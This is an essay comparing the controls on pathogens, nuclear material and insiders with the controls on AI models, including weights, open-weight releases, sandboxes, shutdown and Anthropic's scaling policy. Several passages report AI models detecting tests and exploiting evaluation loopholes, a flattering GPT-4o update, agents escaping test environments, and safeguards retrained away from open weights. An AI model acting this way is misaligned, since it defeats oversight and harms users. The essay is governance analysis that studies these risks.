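# Can the Controls on Dangerous Technologies Be Applied to Artificial Intelligence?

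## What controls on dangerous technologies act on, and what kind of thing an AI system is

Governments, firms and laboratories control dangerous technologies with a fairly small set of methods. Virologists handle lethal organisms in sealed rooms, inspectors count uranium, regulators certify a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers, and exchanges can halt a trading program that malfunctions. Developers and governments have begun to apply these methods to artificial intelligence (AI), particularly to general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, which write text and computer code and increasingly carry out whole tasks on a computer. Whether a control works for AI depends on what it acted on in its original setting and whether AI has anything similar.

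### Where a control can act

Controls can act on a technology at five points. The first is its inputs. A state without enriched uranium or plutonium cannot build a nuclear weapon, even if it has skilled physicists. The second is the people who handle the technology, whom employers and governments vet, train and license. The third is the place that contains it, such as a laboratory, a vault or a closed computer network. The fourth is the decision whether to release it, for example by certifying an aircraft, selling a drug or publishing a paper. After release, the only remaining control is withdrawal, such as grounding a fleet, recalling a batch or cutting off a service.

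If a control fails at one point, the controls at later points have to make up for it. Withdrawal is the last point, so no later control can make up for its failure, and by then more people have the technology than at any earlier point.

### Five conditions

Controls on dangerous technologies usually depend on five conditions: a scarce input, visible activity, an object that stays where someone put it, harm slow enough to react to, and an object that does not itself work against the control. Few technologies meet all five, but a control can still work when one is missing if the others hold. The following sections apply these conditions to AI and to other cases, from pathogens to aircraft.

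Scarcity and visibility tend to go together, and in AI the input most likely to have both is compute, meaning the hardware and the amount of calculation a model needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that large-scale training and use of AI often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, which makes it hard to hide. Chips are physical, so sellers can withhold them and anyone can count them, and a handful of companies dominate several steps in making them. Fissile material is similar, though scholars dispute how far the nuclear comparison holds. The same paper adds that data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to restrict than chips, so scarcity may last only until a developer has built the model.

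The third condition, that the object stays put, fails for anything that can be copied. A count of the stock can reveal that a bar of plutonium was stolen, but not that a file was copied, because copying leaves the original in place.

Controls differ in how quickly they must act. Investigators of an air crash can spend weeks deciding whether to ground a fleet, because a defective aircraft type rarely crashes twice in a week. A faulty trading program can do its damage before people have time to confer, so it needs an automatic shutoff or someone who is already able to stop it.

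Uranium and viruses cannot deliberately evade controls, although a virus may evolve. People can, so guarding against an insider (someone with authorised access who could misuse it) requires precautions other than a lock. AI models seem to fall somewhere in between. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to guide, reports that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. This does not require hostile intent, but an inspection is less useful if its result depends on whether the model can tell that it is being inspected.

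### Smallpox in two laboratories, and horsepox from ordered DNA

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, by the public-health physician Inglesby (2018). The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and almost nobody is immune today. Only two laboratories may officially hold the virus, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the VECTOR centre near Novosibirsk. They need a WHO committee's permission to do research on it, and Inglesby knows of no other pathogen under such restrictive global controls. A 2007 resolution requires WHO to inspect both sites every two years, and WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists visits to Novosibirsk in November 2025 and to Atlanta in spring 2026. The inspectors found nothing at Atlanta that required immediate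 correction, according to WHO (2026).

This is about as well as a material can be controlled, because the samples are few, the activity is visible, and the virus stays in its freezers.

Then a team under David Evans at the University of Alberta built horsepox virus, which is related to the smallpox virus but does not infect people, from DNA ordered from commercial suppliers. The team used nothing from the smallpox stocks in Atlanta or Novosibirsk. The researchers said the work took six months and $100,000 (Berger, 2024, *Policy case study synthesis of horsepox virus 2018*). They told the WHO committee in 2016. Evans sat on that committee, but Inglesby notes that it heard of the work only after he had completed it. The news reached the press in 2017, and the scientific paper followed in January 2018.

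The university's biosafety officers had approved the experiment, and the team reported that it complied with the Canadian biosafety standard. Inglesby objects that those checks protect laboratory staff and neighbours from an accident, whereas the greatest risk came from the published information, which made it easier for somebody else to create smallpox. The laboratory controls worked, but they did not prevent the publication of that information.

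Experts disagree about how much easier the paper made it. Some virologists told reporters that they saw no major technical advance. An analysis from the US National Defense University, *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, describes the experiment as far from trivial but as a demonstration of abilities that scientists already assumed. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, give it more weight because the prevailing view had been that nobody could synthesise viruses of this family, and many molecular biologists could follow the published method. There is less dispute that synthesis is becoming easier. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2016) reports that experts whom WHO convened in June 2015, before the horsepox work became known, concluded that the risk of smallpox returning had increased,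 because making the virus from sequence information would become easier and cheaper and might become possible in small laboratories with poor precautions.

Control of the material is therefore weaker, but the two repositories still keep the virus from nearly everyone, because few people can synthesise it. For those who can, control has to move to other points, above all to the firms that sell DNA. A 2004 US law made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime, with sentences from 25 years to life. Rules on screening DNA orders have been less stable. Epstein and colleagues describe voluntary federal guidance in 2010, a 2023 revision that an executive order made a condition of federal research funding, and a second order in mid-2025 that countermanded the requirement and left the future of screening uncertain. Even a perfect screening rule would only manage the problem. WHO's own committee,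 quoted in Live Science's *People Could Make Smallpox from Scratch in a Lab, Scientists Warn*, accepted that society could no longer entirely rid itself of the threat.

### Weights, running copies, agents and sandboxes

An AI model is information from the start. Making a live virus from a DNA sequence takes equipment, skill and months of work, whereas someone with suitable chips can run a finished model from its file with a few commands.

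That file contains the model's weights. A modern model is a neural network, made of layers of simple, connected calculating units, and each weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. During training, the developer runs vast numbers of examples through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. For a leading model, the first stage alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and development from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. No programmer writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so a developer can't remove a dangerous behaviour by deleting a line of code. Researchers have also found it hard to remove knowledge from a model after training.

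A file of weights does nothing until someone loads it into the memory of suitable machines, which then perform the calculations that turn a question into an answer. This creates a running copy, and one file can supply thousands at once, in different buildings or countries. Stopping a running copy leaves the file intact, and deleting the file may not stop a copy that is already in a machine's memory. Shutdown therefore means stopping the running copies, which is separate from deleting the weights or recalling copies of them.

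Who holds a model's weights makes the largest practical difference. The weights of a hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on machines that the developer or its contractors control, and users send requests and receive answers over a network. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, publishes the weights for anyone to download. This lets a hospital run the model without sending patient data to an outside company, researchers examine it freely, and speakers of a neglected language adapt it to their needs. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of open-weight models, so a capability that only hosted models have today may soon be downloadable.

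Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, add separate filters that screen inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for abuse. Most of these safeguards depend on the developer hosting the model. Someone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave the filters off and undo the refusals with further training. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards.

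A model that only answers questions can do little by itself. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program connects it to tools such as a web browser, a file system or a command line. The model produces an instruction, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats with little human input. The program may run on a customer's laptop while the model's weights stay in the developer's data centre. Every step then depends on a connection that the developer can cut.

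To test agents safely, developers run them in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them from reaching outside systems. A sandbox may block the internet or limit which files the agent can change. It is the closest thing AI has to a containment laboratory, but its barriers are largely software, and many of the agents tested inside are best at working with software.

### Three shutdown situations

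"Switching off an AI" can mean three different tasks, the easiest of which is switching off a model that its developer hosts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what such a developer can do: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. Casper and colleagues describe a case from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside evaluation then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, and every user's next request went to it, whether or not the user wanted the change. A developer can therefore withdraw a hosted model, but somebody must first notice the problem and decide to act, and withdrawing the model does not undo harm it has already caused.

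OpenAI also released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, and has no comparable way to withdraw it. Casper and colleagues count more than three million downloads a month from the sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop offering the file, and hosting sites could remove their copies, which Bengio and colleagues think significantly hinders many casual wrongdoers. But a determined wrongdoer needs only one surviving copy, and the developer has no central way to see who has one. Developers can try to embed identifying marks in a model so that investigators can trace models derived from it, or infer likely misuse from abuse of similar hosted systems, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) rates monitoring after release as underdeveloped even with these techniques. Most people who run published weights do so lawfully and might well obey an order to stop, but the order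 would have to reach each of them, in every country, and would depend on their compliance. The decision to release open weights therefore has to prevent nearly all the harm that withdrawal can prevent for an aircraft or a drug.

The hardest case is a copy running on machines whose owners never authorised it. This could happen if thieves stole the weights of a hosted model, or if an agent acting outside human control, which researchers call loss of control, copied a model onto other people's computers. Bengio and colleagues report no publicly confirmed case of weight theft as of December 2025, but add that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The developer cannot shut down an unauthorised copy, and the owners of the machines, who can, may not know it is there. Someone also has to find every copy, because any that remains can be copied again. The largest models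 run only on expensive specialised chips, which limits where copies can run, but that limit weakens if somebody compresses a model to run on cheaper machines.

If an unauthorised program spreads without a model's weights and relies on requests to a hosted model, the developer can still disable it by refusing those requests, provided the developer can distinguish them from ordinary traffic. Cutting off the service does not affect a program that carries the weights with it.

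## Dangerous organisms in laboratories, and the AI safety levels modelled on them

There are few ways to control a pathogen or a program once it has spread, so biologists put most of their effort into keeping organisms inside the laboratory. They sort the work into four biosafety levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. In 2023 the AI developer Anthropic borrowed the idea for its models and called its grades AI safety levels. The biological scheme is decades older, so there is a record of how it fails and why.

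### The four biosafety levels

A laboratory's level depends mainly on how the organism spreads, how severe a disease it causes, and whether doctors can prevent or treat that disease. Each level keeps the precautions of the one below and adds more.

| Level | Typical organism | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* | An ordinary bench, lab coats and handwashing |
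| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for any step that could throw droplets into the air |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria, the SARS virus | Cabinets for all open work, two sets of self-closing doors, and air that flows inward from the corridor |
| 4 | Ebola virus, smallpox virus | Full-body suits with their own air supply or completely sealed cabinets, filtered exhaust air, and decontamination of everything that leaves |

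The barriers sit one inside another. A safety cabinet is a ventilated box that protects the worker by drawing air away from them and through a filter. The room around it protects everybody else if something gets out of the cabinet. An inspector can check most of this, such as whether a door closes by itself, but it is harder to check whether the staff disinfect spills properly.

Level 4 laboratories are rare. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives a count of 38 worldwide from 2010 and 2011, whereas the United States alone had 1,362 level 3 laboratories in 2008. There is no official worldwide figure for level 3.

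### Asilomar and the weakened host

The levels work best when somebody already knows what the organism does. In the early 1970s molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different species, but they could only guess what the results would do. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter that asked laboratories everywhere to postpone the riskiest of these experiments until the field could meet to discuss them. No law required laboratories to comply, but as far as anyone knows they did.

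About 150 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA work could resume under precautions matched to a rough estimate of its risk, and that a few experiments should wait. Besides the usual physical barriers of cabinets, doors and airflow, they wanted a biological one. This was a host bacterium too weak to survive outside the laboratory, carrying the new DNA on a loop that could not easily pass to other bacteria.

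Roy Curtiss's group at the University of Alabama then bred such a host, a strain of *E. coli* named χ1776. It could not make two substances it needed to build its cell wall and DNA, so it depended on a laboratory to supply them. Bile salts in the gut also killed it. The rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, allowed no more than about one in 100 million cells carrying the new DNA to survive outside the laboratory. The strain was so delicate that researchers found it hard to grow even in the laboratory.

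A weakened host stays weak wherever it goes, so it can make up for the failure of every other barrier, whereas a cabinet gives no protection once the organism has left it.

NIH made the Asilomar recommendations conditions of funding in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as experiments revealed no special hazard. Later versions of those conditions are still in force, but NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy that covers all biohazards, whether or not anyone has altered their DNA.

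### What has got out

Health authorities stopped the international SARS outbreak in July 2003. Within a year the virus had escaped from three laboratories. In Singapore a student caught it from a contaminated sample of a different virus. In Taiwan a scientist cleaned up a spill without full protection. In Beijing staff worked with live virus that they thought a treatment had killed, and the mother of one infected researcher died.

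*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) attributes all three incidents to procedural error. It lists one case each in Singapore and Taiwan and 11 in Beijing, where 747 people were possibly exposed. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* counts only four cases in Beijing, perhaps because it leaves out people who caught the disease outside the laboratory. According to the same source, the Singapore and Beijing laboratories were at level 3. The Taiwanese laboratory was at level 4, the highest level of containment, but this did not protect a man who bypassed the procedure.

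In 2007, the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle and pigs, escaped from a site at Pirbright, in the south of England. A government institute and a vaccine manufacturer shared the site, and both worked with the virus. According to Blacksell and colleagues, contaminated wastewater leaked from old, damaged drains and reached nearby farms. Investigators found that the site's occupants had disagreed about who should maintain the pipes. The ministry that licensed the site also paid for much of its work. Better training of the scientists would not have prevented the escape, because nobody had made a mistake at the bench.

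For 2000 to 2021, Blacksell and colleagues found published reports of 309 laboratory infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 pathogen escapes. Procedural errors caused 69% of the infections. *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, accounted for half of all the infections, mostly through a single outbreak among students and staff in US teaching and clinical laboratories. Only three infections involved organisms in the most dangerous category. Strict precautions may explain that low figure, but so may the small number of people who work with those organisms.

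Most of the 16 escapes infected nobody, but one, from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, in 2019, infected 10,528 people with brucellosis, a bacterial disease that people usually catch from livestock. The factory had used expired disinfectant. That escape infected about 34 times as many people as all the laboratory infections in the review combined, so the average number of people infected per event is a poor guide to how many the next one will infect.

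Safety seems to have improved. A 1951 survey of about 5,000 US laboratories found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. But its researchers asked laboratories directly, whereas Blacksell and colleagues relied on published reports and warn that their figures could be "the tip of the iceberg".

The Canadian figures give an idea of how many infections are missing. Blacksell and colleagues found three in Canada over 22 years. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine in six years, because Canadian laboratories have to report such incidents to the government. Few countries require this, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. The count also depends on how researchers search for cases. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues,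 extended Blacksell's period by only three years, to 2024, and found 712 infections.

Near misses are even more likely to be left out of the published record. US laboratories sent 639 reports of possible releases to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) between 2004 and 2010, and only 11 of them involved an infection. A review of published infections would miss nearly all the rest. Under-reporting also distorts comparisons between countries. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections in Blacksell's review, probably more because American laboratories do and publish more work than because they are more careless. No one can turn these counts into a risk per laboratory, because no one knows how many laboratories there are or how many accidents they had.

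Laboratories with NIH funding must now report exposures at biosafety levels 3 and 4 immediately. A draft policy would require them to report any incident at those levels (NIH, 2026). Like laboratories, AI developers will have an incentive to keep accidents quiet, since a company that publishes its accidents looks worse than one that doesn't.

### Stopping the work

The 1974 halt was a moratorium, which, unlike containment, stops the work itself. A moratorium is suitable when nobody yet knows what precautions to take. Berg's group asked for a pause with a clear purpose and a meeting at the end, and the field was small enough for a letter in a journal to reach almost everyone who could do the experiments.

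The next important case was gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Supporters argued that such work shows which natural mutations to watch for. Critics answered that it creates the kind of pandemic virus people fear, and that the virus might escape from the laboratory.

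Accidents at US government laboratories led to a pause in funding for gain-of-function research. Blacksell and colleagues list three from 2014: a mishandled H5N1 sample, an anthrax incident at the CDC, and the discovery of old smallpox vials in cold storage at NIH, outside the two authorised repositories. None of these was a gain-of-function experiment, but they made it harder to claim that the best laboratories did not make mistakes. In October 2014 the government stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and the related MERS virus, and asked researchers who already had grants to stop as well. NIH later exempted some projects. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing such proposals before funding them.

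The pause gave officials time to commission a long study of risks and benefits and to write rules. But the pause worked by withholding government money, so it did not bind anyone with private or foreign funding.

American policy has since become much stricter. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and to write a new policy within months. By September the deadlines had passed without one (Reason, 2025). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared in July 2026. It bars federal money for research that could seriously harm society and is likely to produce any of seven outcomes. These include making an organism more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, widening the range of species it infects, and re-creating an extinct one. An experiment like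 the horsepox synthesis could fall under the last of these if it were federally funded.

Research that only might produce such an outcome can go ahead if an independent board finds that it does not meet the definition. Researchers have to keep checking after the work begins. If an experiment unexpectedly meets the definition, they must stop it at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report it can lose federal research funding for up to five years.

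As of early October 2026, the earlier suspension is still in force. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects on hold until the agency has written its detailed rules. The agency has given itself 120 days to write them, although the policy allows 180. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November as the expected start of the new system.

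The broad definition is already causing trouble. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). It quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, as saying the policy could prove too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research.

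Even this policy applies only where there is federal funding. According to the policy, stopping the work nationwide would take a new law. It also mostly does not restrict purely computational research. A similar pause would give the government less leverage over leading AI models, because private companies pay for most of their development.

### Anthropic's safety levels and its promise to pause

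Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Level 1 was for systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and level 2 covered the chatbots of the time. Level 3 was for models that would make catastrophic misuse substantially easier than a search engine or a textbook does. Anthropic left the higher levels to be defined later. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains the promise that gave the scheme its force. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before a model reached the next level.

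In October 2024, Anthropic made the mechanism more explicit by setting capability thresholds, each describing something a model might be able to do, and attaching required safeguards to each. One threshold concerns a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make and use biological or chemical weapons. Before going ahead with a model, Anthropic had to make a positive case that the model was well short of the threshold. If it could not, the stronger safeguards applied.

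This happened in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons but could no longer rule it out, so it released the model under level 3. That level includes separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Earlier that month Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not much affect the risk. That may be right, but a biology laboratory cannot redefine biosafety level 3 shortly before it starts work with a level-3 organism.

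Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February 2026, changed the promise to pause. The company now commits to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind.

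Anthropic argues that one company cannot make the world safe by pausing alone. If the more careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers regard the change as a broken commitment. A commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the earlier policy read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have included the condition about competitors from the start.

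The critics are more convincing about what the promise meant. Competition was always the most likely reason to want to break it, and a promise to pause that lapses under competition binds the company mostly when pausing would do it little harm. Anthropic has a stronger case that pausing alone would do little good. The 1974 moratorium worked because everybody joined it, and the second of Anthropic's conditions amounts to an offer to join one. But Berg and his colleagues stopped their own experiments while asking others to do the same.

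Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has had four more revisions since then, up to version 3.4 in July, and still has an appendix on competitors. A developer can also stop without having promised to, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they halted some of their training in 2026 after AI agents got out of test environments.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Filters and locks are barriers around a model. The closest equivalent to Curtiss's bacterium would be a model that stays harmless even after someone steals it or its developer publishes the weights. One way to attempt this is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model doesn't learn it.

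O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed text that might help someone make a biological weapon. To find that text, they used a list of suspicious terms to pick out documents and a small AI classifier to judge them. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

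The filtered models did little better than guessing on test questions about biological threats, and the team saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. The team then attacked its own models, as a thief or a malicious downloader might, by training them further on the missing material about biological threats. The models substantially resisted this training through 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (fragments of words). By the team's measure, filtering protected against such attacks more than ten times better than existing defences that developers add after training.

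This result is promising for open-weight models, but it has a serious limitation. A filtered model could still use the dangerous information when the team supplied it, as a search tool would.

Curtiss's strain was safe because it could not get what it lacked from the outside world. A filtered model lacks information that a user may be able to find elsewhere and give to it. Filtering therefore protects best where the dangerous information is hard to find, or where the user could not recognise it. The experiment also did not show whether a much larger model could work out the missing facts from the ordinary biology it had learned. Filtering is hardly applicable to some dangers, such as hacking, because breaking into computers takes much the same knowledge as programming and repairing them. A developer who filtered out that knowledge would make the model much less useful.

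### Where the comparison holds

Virologists know what Ebola does because it has killed people, so they can choose the biosafety level before they handle the virus. A developer learns what a new AI model can do only by testing it after training, and tests can miss things. The model therefore exists before anyone can say which precautions it needs.

The contrast is much weaker for engineered organisms. Biologists cannot look up the hazard of a newly created organism, and NIH is now asking whether the usual risk groups still make sense when researchers modify an organism. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, points out that the new US policy has moved away from a fixed list of pathogens towards the possible consequences of the research. Anthropic similarly found lists of required controls too rigid for future models, and version 3.0 of its policy calls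 instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. Both changes make sense when the hazard is new, but they give up some of what made the biosafety levels useful, because an outsider can check a physical control such as a door more easily than an argument. Anthropic does provide for outside experts to review some of its arguments.

Asilomar is still the best reason to use graded precautions. The biologists there knew very little about the hazard, so they guessed, applied the strictest containment to the experiments that worried them most, and loosened the rules as results came in. No known epidemic has come from that research. This doesn't prove that the precautions prevented one, because most of the work turned out to be safer than people had feared. But the precautions let useful research resume under tolerable restrictions while biologists learned how dangerous it was, and they would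 have mattered a great deal if the fears had been right. Anthropic followed the same logic when it applied level 3 to a model whose danger it could not rule out. But NIH relaxed its rules because the evidence on the hazard was reassuring, whereas Anthropic changed its pause promise citing the behaviour of its rivals, which has no bearing on how dangerous a model is.

The two schemes also protect against different things. A level-4 laboratory admits only a few trained people and is designed to keep organisms from escaping. A company can offer a model under AI safety level 3 to millions of customers, so most of the safeguards at that level concern what customers ask the model to do. Only the protection of the model's weights resembles a containment laboratory, and it is mainly meant to keep thieves out.

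Biosafety levels also make no provision for an organism that plans. Most laboratory infections come from procedural errors, and a virus benefits from an error only by luck. An AI agent pursuing a goal can try one route after another until it finds a gap that somebody left. Anthropic states in its policy that it cannot make guarantees about systems that may become able to detect and manipulate their tests. Stricter containment helps against such a system only if the containment has no gaps that the system can find. Employers have long faced a similar problem with insiders.

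## Controls on people with dangerous access, and AI agents in the same positions

Banks, armies and laboratories depend on people who could rob, sabotage or betray them, so they have had to develop controls for intelligent beings. Firms now give AI agents some of the same access, including to company files, email and research computers, which raises the question of whether the same controls would work on AI agents.

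### Vetting, second persons and punishment

The Personnel Reliability Program vets the US military staff and contractors who work with nuclear weapons, the systems that command them, and the material inside them. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) reserves these jobs for people certified by a designated official, and tells commanders to have as few such jobs as the mission allows. Candidates go through a background investigation and an interview. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025) reproduces the criteria, which include technical skill, emotional stability, sound judgment, allegiance to the United States and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty".

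Someone who was reliable when hired may be ill, in debt or angry five years later, so the checks continue. The certifying official must observe staff frequently and may review their medical, police, employment and credit records. Staff must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. The official can suspend someone temporarily, for instance while they take medication that might impair them, or withdraw their certification. The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* applies the same kind of continuous evaluation to people with access to nuclear explosive devices and materials.

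The two-person rule guards against threats that vetting misses. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people present must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Separation of duties applies the same idea to office work by splitting a task so that no one can complete it alone. For example, the clerk who requests a payment cannot also approve it. In *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats*, Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall (2005) pair separation of duties with least privilege, which means giving each employee only the access the job requires.

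Criminal law backs up all of these controls. The threat of prison deters people who expect to be caught and have something to lose, but it does little to deter those who are confident they won't be caught.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. At least 22 people fell ill and five of them died. After seven years the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had worked at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland since 1980, had carried out the attacks alone.

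The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) sets out the case against Ivins. Investigators traced the spores to a flask he had created and maintained. He had been alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which was unusual for him, and he could not explain why. The anthrax vaccine programme he had spent his career on was failing before the attacks and revived after them. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court has tested the evidence.

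The scientific evidence is weaker than the Justice Department made it sound. The FBI asked the National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academies, to examine it. Its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the genetic results were consistent with the spores originating in Ivins's flask but did not prove it, partly because some of the shared mutations might have arisen separately. The review concluded that science alone could not establish where the spores came from, and it took no view on anyone's guilt. The FBI replied that its conclusions also rested on a traditional investigation, according to the Washington Times (2011).

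Vetting failed whether or not Ivins was guilty. CBS News' *Panel* describes a court-ordered review, mostly by psychiatrists, which found that he had a history of mental illness that should have kept him away from anthrax from the start. He left this history off his annual medical forms. He did name a psychiatrist who had treated him, and he signed waivers that allowed background investigators to interview her and read her records, but they never did either. In his last months at the laboratory, many colleagues saw him deteriorate and did not report it.

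*Psychiatrists agree*, in the Bend Bulletin, reports that the review also found that the job he took in 1980 required a "secret" clearance. An Army officer told the Associated Press that the military granted him a clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters. An article in The Hospitalist objects to psychiatrists helping to build a case against him. That is a reasonable objection to using his medical history as evidence of a crime, but that history was certainly relevant to whether he should have had the flask.

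The Personnel Reliability Program also relies on self-reporting and reporting by colleagues, the controls that failed here. A two-person rule would at least have put a witness in the laboratory at night.

### How insiders get past the controls

The anthrax case is one of many in which an organisation missed or ignored warning signs. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects such failures from armies, banks, intelligence agencies and nuclear sites. It cites a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the insiders had already worried a supervisor or coworker. Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood in 2009, had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues for years, yet all his official evaluations were positive. Removing him would have taken a lot of paperwork, and he was about to transfer to another base, where others would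 supervise him.

Insiders also learn how the controls work. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's own database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him, and avoided transfers within the FBI that would have required a lie-detector test. A Justice Department inquiry listed his belief that he could get away with it among his reasons for spying. Guards committed 41% of the insider thefts recorded in one database of guarded non-nuclear sites, so hiring more guards does not automatically make a site safer.

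Requiring two people does not always help either. The vault of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland opened only if two managers worked together, but in 2004 robbers kidnapped the families of two managers and took £26 million. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards conspired to kill her. Conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in the same database, yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

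Bunn and Sagan think Ivins probably did not intend to kill many people and mainly wanted to revive interest in anthrax. Screening for loyalty or terrorist ties would miss someone like him, because he was not working for an enemy.

Bunn and Sagan chose these cases because the controls failed, so the cases cannot show how often controls fail, and they accept that serious incidents may well be rare. They recommend using several layers of protection, trusting none of them completely, and making tests as realistic as possible. The guards at the Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee did very well in mock attacks until 2003, and inspectors then discovered that managers had been telling the guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings the attackers would target.

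### What the controls assume about a person

All of these methods assume that an employee has one body, cannot be copied, is roughly as capable as the people in charge, has something to lose, and usually does not go wrong at the same moment as a colleague. None of these assumptions is fully true of AI agents.

An employer can suspend a person by taking away their badge, but an AI agent may have many copies running at once. If one copy is unreliable, the others probably have the same fault, so suspending the agent means cutting off all of them. The developer can do this if the model is hosted, but not if its weights are open. Many copies are also harder to supervise, because a manager who can watch a handful of employees cannot read everything that a thousand agents produce in an afternoon.

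The second person needs comparable ability because they have to understand what the first is doing. A programmer reviewing an agent's code may still be able to follow it, but much more slowly than the agent writes it.

An AI agent has no salary or reputation to lose, and no freedom of the kind that makes people fear prison. But it also has no debts to exploit and no family to kidnap. To turn an agent against its operator, an attacker would have to deceive it, for instance with a forged message, or get access to its training.

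### Models as insider threats

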